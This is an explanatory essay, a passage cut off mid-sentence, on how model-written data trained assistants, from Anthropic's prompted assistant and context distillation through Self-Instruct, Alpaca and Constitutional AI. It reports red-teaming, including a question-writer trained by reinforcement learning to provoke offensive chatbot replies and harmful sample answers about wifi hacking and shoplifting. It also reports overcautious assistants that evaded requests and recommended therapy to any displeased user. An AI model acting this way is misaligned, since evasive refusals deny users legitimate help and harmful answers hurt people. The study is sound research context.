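Anthropic's first assistant was a pretrained model given a long prompt, with no fine-tuning. Askell and colleagues wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, between a "Human" and an "Assistant" who is always polite, helpful and accurate. They put this text before a user's message and had the model continue it. The most likely continuation of a long transcript full of helpful replies is another helpful reply, so next-token prediction is enough to produce an assistant. The reply ends when the model generates the label "Human:", which marks the next speaker's turn.

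Two members of the team wrote the prompt without much planning, before anyone had designed the tests for it. None of the prompt's 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because it didn't fit the assistant's character. A single conversation may be enough to produce most of the prompt's effect. With only one, the largest model (52 billion parameters) still won 47% of comparisons against the same model with the full prompt.

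With the prompt, models of 13 and 52 billion parameters got slightly better at writing Python functions, while smaller models got worse. Askell and colleagues think the prompt confused the smaller models.

This case complicates the claim about AI feedback. A prompted model with no instruction tuning could hold a conversation and attempt whatever task the user set. It is less clear how well it did so, because Askell and colleagues didn't compare it with an instruction-tuned model. They also left out the unprompted model because it would rarely have kept to the dialogue format. OpenAI's rankings suggest that the prompted model would have ranked below one fine-tuned on good demonstrations.

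### Context distillation

A long prompt adds computation to every request and leaves less room for the conversation. Anthropic's prompt filled most of the 8,192 tokens its models could read at a time.

Fine-tuning the model on the text of the prompt has a different effect from putting the prompt in its input. Askell and colleagues give the example of counting. If a model's input contains the numbers from 1 to 63, it predicts 64 next. If developers fine-tune the model on that list instead, it learns that texts tend to look like the list, so it doesn't predict that a new text will open with 64. Similarly, fine-tuning on 14 conversations makes those conversations more likely, but the aim is a model that behaves as if they were in its input.

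Their solution, context distillation, trains the model to make the same predictions without the prompt that it would have made with it. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ).

C is the prompt, X is some other text, p₀ is the original model, and p_θ is the model in training, whose weights are θ. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. At each position in the text, it is the sum over possible next tokens of

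p₀(token | C, text so far) × log [p₀(token | C, text so far) / p_θ(token | text so far)].

The prompt C appears only in the terms for the original model. The model being trained does not receive C as input, so training can reduce the loss only by changing the weights to reproduce the prompt's effect.

For example, suppose a user asks for help and the original model, given the prompt, assigns "Sure" a probability of 0.6 as the next word. The model in training, which doesn't see the prompt, assigns it 0.1. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, the loss is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. It falls to zero when the model in training also assigns "Sure" a probability of 0.6.

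The team ran the 52-billion-parameter model with the prompt over a mixture of ordinary pretraining text and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. They stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens at each position, combined the rest into a fifty-first category, and trained models of every size to match these probabilities. The distilled model was nearly as good as the prompted one, which contractors preferred about 53% of the time.

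In context distillation, people had written the text, but a prompted language model with no training beyond pretraining supplied every training target. So by December 2021, Anthropic had found a use for model-generated training data that didn't require an instruction-tuned model. The data consisted of probabilities, however, which are very different from a written critique.

### The helpful-only and helpful-and-harmless assistants

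Anthropic's RLHF assistants of April 2022 started from the distilled model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, the workers asked for help with any task involving text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they red-teamed the model, deliberately trying to provoke it into bad behaviour such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The team gathered about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

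Anthropic's researchers let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and didn't screen the workers for agreement. The researchers later found that they agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not use supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Apart from the 14 conversations behind the distilled model, nobody wrote example answers for the model to imitate. Anthropic trained the preference model first on millions of pairs from public websites, then on human comparisons. For pairs from Stack Exchange, for instance, the team treated the answer with more votes as the better one.

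The team also needed prompts for reinforcement learning, and they had a language model write most of them. They gave it about ten good human queries as examples and had it produce more, which added 369,000 prompts to the 137,000 from the human data. Training was about equally efficient on either kind, so few-shot prompting could already supply usable prompts, if not answers.

Anthropic later wrote that RLHF significantly improved the models' ability to follow instructions in these experiments. The evidence from coding is more mixed. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to large models trained on Python, using ordinary conversations that contained almost no code. The models got better at programming, presumably because they followed instructions better, but prompting the original models with a couple of coding examples improved them slightly more.

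RLHF raised average zero-shot scores on standard tests for Anthropic's models with 13 and 52 billion parameters and lowered them for its smaller ones. FLAN's instruction tuning went from harmful to useful at a similar model size. The similarity may be a coincidence, since nearly all of Anthropic's comparisons involved replies from the 52-billion-parameter model, which could have put the smaller models at a disadvantage.

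Bai and colleagues trained helpful-only assistants on helpfulness comparisons, and helpful-and-harmless assistants on those plus harmlessness comparisons. The two goals often conflict. A preference model trained on only one set of comparisons did much worse than chance on the other, so its preferences were systematically wrong for that goal. If a user asks how to rob a bank, a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal, so a preference model trained only on helpfulness will reliably score the plan higher.

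Larger preference models handled the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data better. When the team multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

The assistants showed the same conflict. At one point, many of them recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to how they collected the data. "I can't answer that" earns a good score on almost any red-teaming prompt, and a model can learn to say it just by recognising dangerous topics, whereas being helpful is harder to learn. Because the workers had always chosen the more harmful reply, each conversation got worse as it went on, and the data contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a bad request. The team wanted the model to act more like a hostage negotiator, staying in the conversation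 and explaining its objection. They partly fixed the problem with a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

### How the two routes differ

Most academic tasks come with a correct answer, or at least a reference answer, so researchers could collect millions of examples and score a model automatically. A request for ideas to revive someone's enthusiasm for their career has no such answer, so someone has to write a good response or judge which of two is better. Human feedback therefore required paid workers, and its datasets were much smaller.

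The separation wasn't complete, because OpenAI's preference model for InstructGPT started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on nine public academic datasets, including BoolQ, OpenBookQA and Winogrande. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this mostly to "historical reasons" and got similar results without those datasets.

The aims also differed. Wei and colleagues built FLAN to score higher on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI wanted a model that does what the user intends, including things the user doesn't spell out, such as not making up facts. On tasks where the response should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Anthropic wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, so it had to deal with requests that a good assistant should turn down, which rarely appear in benchmarks of translation and entailment.

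OpenAI told its labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, and the resulting model, InstructGPT, usually followed instructions. This made it easier to steer toward both less toxic and more toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues had models complete sentences and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the text from 0 to 1. With no instruction, the largest InstructGPT model scored 0.234 and the largest GPT-3 model scored 0.231. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT scored 0.196 and GPT-3 scored 0.233. With an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 scored 0.285.

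Anthropic's helpful-only model had a similar weakness, and crowdworkers found it far easier to get harmful responses from it than from the helpful-and-harmless model. This would be a serious fault in a public product, but it made the model a suitable starting point for Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic used AI feedback to train it to be harmless.

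## Training data written by models: Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions

Anthropic had a language model write most of the prompts for its April 2022 assistants, but still used a preference model trained on human comparisons to judge which replies were good. In December 2022, the month Constitutional AI appeared, two research teams had models write both the requests and the answers. Their datasets, Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions, are the main academic evidence for the second premise, that a model can produce usable training data. They seem to conflict on whether that model needs instruction tuning first.

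### Self-training, distillation and new tasks

In self-training, researchers start with unlabelled inputs for one task. A model might label 10,000 film reviews as positive or negative and then train on its own labels. People chose the task and collected the reviews, so the model adds only the labels.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. The student can pick up behaviors that the teacher learned in its own training, including from human labelers.

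A model can also generate the task itself. GPT-3 wrote the instruction "Describe your favorite video game using only verbs", the input "The Legend of Zelda", and the answer "Explore, fight, solve, upgrade, repeat".

When a weaker model trains on tasks that a strong model invented, the method is also distillation, and any improvement may come from human feedback that the strong model received earlier. Such feedback can't explain the improvement when a base model trains on text it wrote itself, so these cases are better evidence of what pretraining alone can supply.

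### Datasets from base models, 2021 and early 2022

Schick and Schütze (2021), in *Generating Datasets with Pretrained Language Models*, used GPT-2 to make pairs of sentences labelled by how similar their meanings are. GPT-2 had done very badly at crowdworkers' jobs in *The Turking Test*. Their prompt gave a task, such as writing two sentences that mean the same thing, then a first sentence, then the words "Sentence 2:" and an opening quotation mark. GPT-2 then wrote the second sentence, which ended at the first quotation mark it produced. To get pairs with other labels, they changed the task to ask for sentences that are "somewhat similar" or "on completely different topics".

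The model tended to write sentences that were too similar for the label. To correct this, Schick and Schütze compared each token's probability under the intended task, p, with its highest probability under the tasks that call for more similarity, p′. Whenever p was lower, they multiplied it by

exp(λ(p − p′)), with λ = 100.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.02 under "somewhat similar" and 0.05 under "mean the same thing". The difference is −0.03, so the factor is exp(−3), or about 0.05. GPT-2 then becomes very unlikely to generate that token. Without this correction, a model trained on the data scored 65.5 instead of 76.1 on one group of similarity tests.

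The dataset was still noisy. Schick and Schütze checked 100 pairs by hand and found that only 47% of those meant to have the same meaning did. GPT-2 had paraphrased "A man is playing the cello" as "The cello is playing the man". Even so, a small model trained on the dataset averaged 75.2 on seven similarity tests when the first sentence of each pair came from one of the test benchmarks, without its labels, and 73.8 when GPT-2 wrote both sentences. The same kind of model averaged 74.2 when trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs that people had labelled for entailment.

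GPT-2's tasks in *The Turking Test* had been harder, but the prompts also differed. Schick and Schütze prompted the model with a one-line task and a sentence to complete, and used punctuation to determine where the answer ended.

DeepMind researchers used a similar method to test a chatbot in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022). They gave Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, the start of a numbered list headed "List of questions to ask someone:". They cut each continuation at the first question mark and repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions. A classifier they had trained on conversations with chatbots flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive. That rate was enough because a test question that exposes a fault is useful even if most of the others expose none.

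Perez and colleagues then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning to provoke more offensive replies. With the weakest penalty for drifting from its starting point, more than 40% of its questions succeeded, but most were versions of the same question. 78% contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

### How Self-Instruct writes a task

Both of those projects produced one kind of text for one purpose. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) set out to generate instructions of every kind. Yizhong Wang had led *Super-NaturalInstructions*, with its 1,616 human-written tasks. For *Self-Instruct*, the team and their labmates wrote only 175 tasks, each with one worked answer, and had the untuned GPT-3 write the rest.

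The first step produces instructions. A prompt headed "Come up with a series of tasks:" lists eight instructions and ends with "Task 9:", so GPT-3 continues the list. Six of the eight come from the human-written tasks, and the other two are instructions GPT-3 wrote earlier, which add variety. One instruction GPT-3 produced this way was "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels."

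GPT-3 then identifies whether the new task is a classification task, one whose answer comes from a short list of labels. The prompt contains 31 example instructions, each marked yes or no. The vowel task should get a "no", because its answers are word lengths and vowel counts, which don't come from a short list.

For tasks of that kind, GPT-3 writes the input first and then the output. The prompt contains several finished tasks, including sorting a list of numbers and making a sentence sound more professional, followed by the new instruction. For the vowel task, GPT-3 wrote "hello" as the input and "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2" as the output, which is correct.

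For classification tasks, Self-Instruct reversed the order and had GPT-3 write the possible labels first, then an input to fit each one. When GPT-3 wrote the inputs first for a task about spotting grammatical errors, they were usually grammatical, so almost every example would have had the same label.

In the last step, a program filters the results, adding a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction is below 0.7. ROUGE-L depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the moon" share five of six words, which gives 0.83, so the program would reject the second. "Compose a verse on the sea" asks for nearly the same thing as the first, but it would pass because the two share only "a", "the" and "sea", which gives 0.5.

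Other filters remove duplicate examples, outputs that repeat the input, and instructions that mention images or graphs, but none of them checks whether an answer is right.

Finally, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the data GPT-3 had written. They varied the layout so that the model wouldn't depend on one format. For instance, the vowel task could appear with or without the label "Task:" before it.

### What GPT-3 gained from its own data

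The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples for about $600, or less than a cent per example. One researcher checked 200 of the examples. The instruction made sense in 92% of them, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was acceptable in 58%. Only 54% were valid in all three respects. In one invalid example, GPT-3 answered "What is your salary?" with Python code that returns a variable called salary.

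Wang and colleagues tested the trained model on the 119 unseen tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, giving it each task's definition but no worked examples. They also trained copies of GPT-3 on 50,000 examples from each of two academic collections.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | ROUGE-L score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 | T0 data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | OpenAI's human demonstrations | 40.8 |
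| GPT-3 | *Super-NaturalInstructions* | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct and *Super-NaturalInstructions* | 51.6 |

After training on its own flawed output, GPT-3 nearly matched InstructGPT-001, an early version of InstructGPT that OpenAI trained by supervised fine-tuning. People supplied only 175 examples.

The jump from 6.8 to 39.9 exaggerates how much GPT-3 learned, though. Untuned GPT-3 often didn't stop after answering, and the team set no stop sequence, a string at which OpenAI's software would cut the text off. ROUGE-L penalises extra words heavily. If the reference answer is "yes" and a model writes "yes" followed by 30 other words, it scores about 6 out of 100. An untuned T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 25.7 on the same test, and it is unlikely to have understood the tasks better than GPT-3 did, so some of the gain must come from learning to stop. Scores on this benchmark also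 levelled off after only a few hundred instructions, which fits the earlier evidence that models learn the form of an answer quickly.

The second test is more informative about real use. The team wrote 252 requests that a user might make, such as planning a road trip or drafting a blog outline, and rated the responses without seeing which model had produced them. The model trained on Self-Instruct gave acceptable responses only 5 percentage points less often than InstructGPT-001, and it did far better than the copies trained on academic data. On this test, more data improved results up to about 16,000 instructions. OpenAI had found the FLAN and T0 data poorly suited to its customers' requests, and this result suggests that a base model can write more suitable data than researchers could assemble from existing datasets. The raters had also created the test and the method, so an independent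 repeat would be stronger evidence.

When Self-Instruct used a later InstructGPT model to rewrite all of GPT-3's answers, the trained model's human ratings improved by a further 10%. GPT-3's instructions were mostly fine, but its answers were the weak part of the data.

### Unnatural Instructions

In *Unnatural Instructions* (2022), Honovich, Scialom and colleagues at Tel Aviv University and Meta started with even fewer examples, using 15 from *Super-NaturalInstructions* in five sets of three. They generated the data with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already instruction-tuned.

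Each prompt shows three examples and the heading for a fourth. Each example has an instruction, an input and any constraints on the answer, such as "The output should be 'Yes' or 'No'", but no output. The model writes the fourth in the same form, sampling with a lot of randomness so that the tasks vary.

A separate step produces the answer. The model receives the new instruction, input and constraints, followed by "Output:", and this time always picks the most likely next token. Separating the steps allows variety in the tasks without randomness in the answers. When the team merged the two steps, a model trained on the resulting data scored 45.2 instead of 46.9.

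This gave 68,478 core examples. Unnatural Instructions then used a model to rephrase the instructions, many of which were written in the same stiff style as the seed examples. For example, a long definition of a recipe-sorting task became a question about whether the dish is savory or sweet. Combining the new phrasings with the existing inputs and outputs brought the total to 240,670 examples.

In a sample of 200 core examples from Unnatural Instructions, 113 (56.5%) were correct. Nine had incomprehensible instructions, 35 had inputs that didn't match the task, and 43 had wrong outputs. In Self-Instruct, which used the untuned GPT-3, 54% were correct. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because different people judged different tasks, but instruction tuning the generator doesn't seem to have made the raw data much more accurate.

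Honovich and colleagues argue that a model can still learn from a faulty example. According to one instruction, the input would contain a list of countries, their capitals and some clues, but it contained only a clue about a capital on two continents. The model answered "Istanbul, Turkey". Istanbul lies on two continents but isn't Turkey's capital, which somewhat weakens the example.

Each core example cost about 2 cents, compared with 50 cents to a dollar for human annotation. At those rates, the core set cost roughly $1,400, while human annotators would have charged at least $34,000. If only the correct examples count, each cost about 3.5 cents.

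The trained models were also competitive. An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on 64,000 of the core examples scored 51.9 on *Super-NaturalInstructions*, against 54.0 for one trained on 64,000 examples from that collection. On LMentry, a test of elementary language tasks, the model trained on generated data scored higher, at 42.0 against 34.6. Training on the full set, which included rephrased instructions, raised the LMentry score to 50.7 but lowered the *Super-NaturalInstructions* score to 49.3, probably because the original instructions matched that benchmark's style.

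### The conflict over untuned GPT-3

Honovich and colleagues also tried replacing their generator with untuned GPT-3. They trained T5 on 2,000 examples from each of three combinations and measured ROUGE-L on validation tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions*.

| Instructions and inputs written by | Outputs written by | Score of the trained T5 |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
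| Untuned GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| Untuned GPT-3 | Untuned GPT-3 | 4.1 |

Untuned GPT-3 was nearly as good as the tuned model at inventing tasks, and using it for this lowered the score by only 4.5 points. Its answers were much worse. Training T5 on them was apparently worse than no instruction tuning, since untuned T5 scored 24.3 on the benchmark's separate test set.

In Self-Instruct, untuned GPT-3 wrote both the instructions and the outputs, and the trained model scored 39.9. This seems to count against the conclusion in Unnatural Instructions that writing outputs "does seem to require some level of instruction tuning". That conclusion would directly support the first premise, since AI feedback also depends on what the model writes in response to an instruction.

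The problem was in GPT-3's outputs, not in the difference between the trained models or the small dataset. T5 reached 44.2 with only 2,000 examples when text-davinci-002 supplied the outputs. When Honovich and colleagues read GPT-3's outputs, they found that it often began with the right answer and then repeated itself or went off topic. A model trained on such text would presumably learn to do the same.

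The most likely explanation, though neither paper tested it, is that Self-Instruct showed GPT-3 worked answers and *Unnatural Instructions* did not. Self-Instruct's prompt contained finished tasks, which showed how long an answer should be and what comes after it. In *Unnatural Instructions*, the output step gave GPT-3 only an instruction and input. GPT-3 also did badly without worked answers in Self-Instruct's own evaluation, scoring 6.8, although Self-Instruct had used the same model to write thousands of acceptable answers.

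*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) later used worked examples as a general way to make base models act as assistants. Its method places a fixed 1,011-token prefix before every request, containing three examples and a description of the assistant's role.

Self-Instruct's software settings could also have removed much of the rambling, without any help from the examples. Self-Instruct cut off each output as soon as GPT-3 wrote "Task:", limited it to 300 tokens, and applied a penalty that discourages repetition. But the effect of the cut-off partly depended on the examples. Every finished task in the prompt began with "Task:", so GPT-3 was likely to write that word when it moved on to a new one. With a bare instruction, it was much less likely to do so, and the cut-off might never have been triggered.

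The earlier projects suggest that a clear stopping point can be enough to get useful text from a base model without showing it any finished examples. Schick and Schütze did this with a quotation mark, and Perez and colleagues did it with a question mark. Their texts were only a sentence long, so they are weak evidence that this would work for a recipe or a critique. Honovich and colleagues thought that trimming the outputs might help, but left it for later work.

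Unnatural Instructions also tested a merged version that writes the instruction, input and output in one step and includes outputs in its three examples, but only with text-davinci-002. Running it with untuned GPT-3 would have shown whether adding worked answers to the examples was enough to fix that model's outputs.

The closest later test is in *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025), which compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B at generating school maths problems. Given three examples, each version generated 1,000 problems with solutions. The team then trained a small, already instruction-tuned model on each set and tested it on 500 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

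| Training data | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 21.8% |
| Written by the tuned model | 17.8% |
| Written by the base model | 22.4% |
| Written by the tuned model, then revised by it | 25.4% |
| Written by the base model, then revised by the tuned model | 29.8% |

When its prompt included worked examples, the base model avoided the disastrous results seen in 2022, but training on its data gained only three questions out of 500 over no training. The big improvement came when the tuned model corrected the base model's problems. A base model from 2024 may have seen instructions in pretraining, so this isn't strong evidence about GPT-3.

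Self-Instruct showed that a model can generate useful training data without instruction tuning. Instruction tuning helped in practice, mainly with writing and correcting answers. In AI feedback, the stopping problem affects critiques and revisions but not A-or-B judgements.

### Alpaca and the imitation criticism

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford made the approach famous with *Alpaca*, released in March 2023. They used Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks and a simplified version of its method, but generated the examples with text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's best instruction-following models. Generating 52,000 examples cost less than $500, and fine-tuning Meta's base model LLaMA 7B on them cost less than $100.

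Alpaca's five student authors compared it blind with text-davinci-003 on Self-Instruct's user requests, and Alpaca won 90 times to 89. The result surprised the team, who warned that the test was limited. Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003, which had generated its training data. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which the city hadn't been for decades. The team later took down the public demo because of hosting costs and weak content filters.

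Alpaca learned from a stronger teacher model, unlike GPT-3 in Self-Instruct, though it is sometimes treated as a cheaper version of the same method. GPT-3 had improved by training on its own text, with 175 human examples as a guide. Alpaca's teacher had already been trained on OpenAI's human data, so Alpaca benefited from that data without its team paying for it. OpenAI's terms of use forbade using its outputs to develop competing models, which was one reason the team limited Alpaca to academic research.

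Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, argued that models like Alpaca seemed to match the models they imitated but did not. They trained base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general academic subjects, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. Scores improved with a larger base model but not with more imitation data.

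One of their examples shows how raters could miss this. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the imitation model copied the structure of ChatGPT's reply, with an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. Its answer sounded authoritative, but the explanation was completely wrong.

Imitation did work on a narrow target. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of one benchmark, starting from ten examples. Training on these brought LLaMA's accuracy on that benchmark much closer to ChatGPT's. Their criticism therefore applies to copying a stronger model's general abilities from a modest sample of its conversations. They still thought imitation could save the cost of human annotation if the base model was strong enough.

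This seems right, and it fits the earlier finding that instruction tuning mostly teaches a model how to present what it already knows. It counts against reading Alpaca's 90 wins as proof of equal ability. It applies less to methods that train a model on its own output, because those aren't meant to import knowledge from a better model. But it is a reason to distrust preference labels. If crowdworkers reward a confident style and overlook factual errors, a preference model trained on their choices will learn to do the same, and an AI judge may have the same weakness.

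### Filtering the data

Answers were the weak part of generated data, so one solution was to take them from people and have a model write the instructions. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) started with 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. It used these pairs to train one copy of LLaMA to answer instructions and another to generate the instruction that a given text would answer. The second copy then wrote instructions for 502,000 passages from web pages. For a passage explaining how to prune roses, it might write "How do I prune roses?"

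Training on these pairs without filtering them didn't improve the model's ability to follow instructions, no matter how many the team used. They then had the instruction-following copy rate each pair out of five, trained a better model on the pairs it rated highly, and had that model rate all the pairs again. Training on the 41,821 highest-rated pairs did help, and the results kept improving as the team added more pairs of that quality.

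This is a simple form of AI feedback, in which a model's scores decide what goes into its own training data. Li and colleagues needed the 3,200 human examples to get a model that could give those scores. They also compared how quickly various datasets improved LLaMA 7B as they grew, by fitting

win rate = α log N + C,

where N is the number of examples, C is a constant, and a higher α means that extra data helps more. The filtered pairs had an α of 6.95, Alpaca's data 1.99, and a later version of the FLAN collection 0.22. The win rates came from comparisons with text-davinci-003 on open-ended requests, so this measure favours datasets that resemble such requests, as FLAN's mostly don't.

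Self-Instruct got a large gain from data that was nearly half flawed, while Li and colleagues got none until they filtered theirs. This difference is still puzzling, but the models' starting points may explain it. GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, so it could gain a lot just by learning to answer and stop. Li and colleagues' LLaMA model had usually been trained on the 3,200 good examples already, so it had little left to learn from noisy ones.

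### Model collapse

A separate worry is model collapse, which can happen when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Zhu and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and others, describe it as a drift toward the most probable kinds of text, which makes a model's output worse and less varied.

Rare topics can disappear by chance when models are trained on model-written data. Suppose one instruction in 1,000 is about beekeeping, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 instructions, the chance that none mentions beekeeping is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, a new model trained only on those instructions would never write about beekeeping, and neither would its successors. Each generation can lose more topics in the same way.

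In the example, each generation's data replaces the last, and the usual reply is that developers don't work this way. If they keep the original instructions and add the new ones, beekeeping stays in the training data however often they repeat the process. Larger samples also help. With 10,000 instructions, the chance of losing beekeeping in one generation falls to about 0.005%. Developers can also filter the output or correct it with outside information, so that the next model doesn't learn from everything the last one wrote.

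The reply is convincing for Self-Instruct, because GPT-3 trained on its own data only once, after pretraining on a huge amount of human text, and people wrote six of the eight instructions in each prompt. It is less convincing for a milder loss of variety, which can happen in a single round. Perez and colleagues saw this when their model kept writing about invisibility, and Wang and colleagues saw it when GPT-3 kept writing grammatical sentences for a task about grammatical errors. Wang and colleagues also warned that their method could amplify a model's social biases.

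### Use in 2025 and 2026

By early 2025, developers routinely used model-generated data. Zhu and colleagues give Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Nemotron 4 as examples of leading models trained with it. Developers used models to write instructions and answers and to label preferences.

Most developers now generate data with an instruction-tuned model, as Alpaca's creators did, rather than a base model, as in Self-Instruct. This gives them cleaner answers with some loss of variety. When Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B write 500 posts, choosing one of 20 online discussion groups to imitate each time, the tuned version covered 14 of the groups and the base version covered 19.

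## Constitutional AI: what each step asks of the model

Self-Instruct taught a base model to answer requests. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published on 15 December 2022, also trains a model on model-written text, but it starts from a more capable model, Anthropic's helpful-only assistant. That assistant complied too readily with harmful requests, while Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless assistant was often evasive. Anthropic wanted a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why, and wanted to train it without asking crowdworkers which answers were harmful.

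The method has two stages. In the first, the helpful-only model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers, and Anthropic fine-tunes a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers, and its choices replace crowdworkers' harmlessness judgements in otherwise ordinary RLHF. Each stage has its own list of 16 written principles, and each critique, revision and comparison follows one drawn at random. Anthropic describes its selection of principles as "fairly ad hoc" and said in a 2023 policy memo that its product, Claude, uses a different set.

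### Requests and first answers

The first stage needs requests that tend to produce harmful answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them while red-teaming earlier models. Anthropic gave a pretrained base model some examples and had it write 140,335 more, about 77% of the total. Writing these requests takes little capability, as DeepMind had already shown with Gopher, and even a badly worded request can provoke a harmful answer.

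The helpful-only model then answered each request. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended a made-up app called VeryEasyHack. A refusal would have left little to correct in the next step.

### Critique and revision

Anthropic next added a critique request to the conversation. In the wifi case, it asked the model to identify ways in which its last response was harmful, unethical or illegal, and the model wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Anthropic then asked the model to remove the harmful content, and the model wrote a reply advising against the idea. Anthropic paired that reply with the original request and left out the critique, so the training data shows a model answering well the first time. The new pair has the same form as the old one, so the model could repeat the process with another principle.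 It did this four times for each original request, for a total of about 731,000 revisions.

The helpful-only model sometimes wrote a revision when it should have written a critique, or the reverse. RLHF hadn't made it reliable enough to do this from instructions alone. Anthropic fixed this with a few-shot prompt of five worked examples in a fixed format. In two of them, the answer is already fine and the revision repeats it word for word, which shows the model that it doesn't always have to change something. Another contains the statement that arson "should be condoned", presumably a slip for "condemned". That example can still show what a critique looks like and where it ends, which is what the model was getting wrong.

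One of Anthropic's samples shows all four rounds. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model suggests going at a busy time and taking small items. In the first critique, the model correctly objects that this is practical advice on committing a crime, and its first revision advises against theft and mentions food banks. In the second critique, it calls that answer "perfect". In the third, it says the answer should point out that theft is illegal, although the answer already does. In the fourth, it objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, probably because it had drawn the principle about children, and the final revision no longer mentions the law.

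This sample seems typical. Anthropic found that the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content and later ones made only minor improvements. A preference model trained on human harmlessness comparisons gave each successive revision a higher score, but such scores become less reliable as they rise. A preference model trained on helpfulness comparisons gave the revisions lower scores than the original answers.

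Anthropic tested whether the critiques were needed by asking models to revise their answers without writing one first. For small models, revisions written after a critique scored as less harmful than direct ones, but for large models the critiques made almost no difference. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than its first answers. So the model had to be able to write a better answer when told to, but it didn't have to identify the first one's faults correctly. Anthropic kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, though an inaccurate critique doesn't reliably explain why an answer changed.

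The number of principles didn't affect the harmlessness scores. The team expected a longer list to produce more varied revisions, but didn't measure this. Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* later found that the largest models could learn harmless behaviour from roughly one principle, "do what's best for humanity".

### Fine-tuning on the revisions

Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds. To preserve helpfulness, the team also trained it on the helpful-only model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests, with two answers per request. They call the resulting model SL-CAI, where SL stands for "supervised learning".

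This step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the pretrained model needs no special ability. It is also distillation, because SL-CAI learned to follow instructions from hundreds of thousands of answers by a model trained with human feedback, much as Alpaca later learned from text-davinci-003. This stage therefore still depended on instruction tuning, even though it started from a pretrained model.

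Scott Alexander (2023), in *Constitutional AI: RLHF On Steroids*, argues that a model can improve by training on its own corrections because a language model can have learned much more about ethics than its behaviour reflects. A model that can write a decent argument against lying may still give false answers, and the method trains it to apply what it has learned. This is his response to the worry, which he compares to one about perpetual motion, that the model is learning ethics only from text it has just written. The grocery store case fits his explanation, since the model identified what was wrong with its advice as soon as someone asked. The explanation also implies that a model can't correct a harm it has never learned to recognise.

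### Labels from a pretrained model

In the second stage, SL-CAI writes two responses to each of the 182,831 harmful requests, and a feedback model decides which is better. In the main runs, the feedback model is a pretrained language model with no instruction tuning. Its prompt contains several completed comparisons, followed by the A-or-B question described in the first section. Under one principle, the model has to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.

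Anthropic takes the log-probability that the feedback model gives to each option and normalises the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose A has a log-probability of −1.2 and B has −2.0. The probabilities are e^(−1.2), or about 0.301, and e^(−2.0), or about 0.135, and the target for A is

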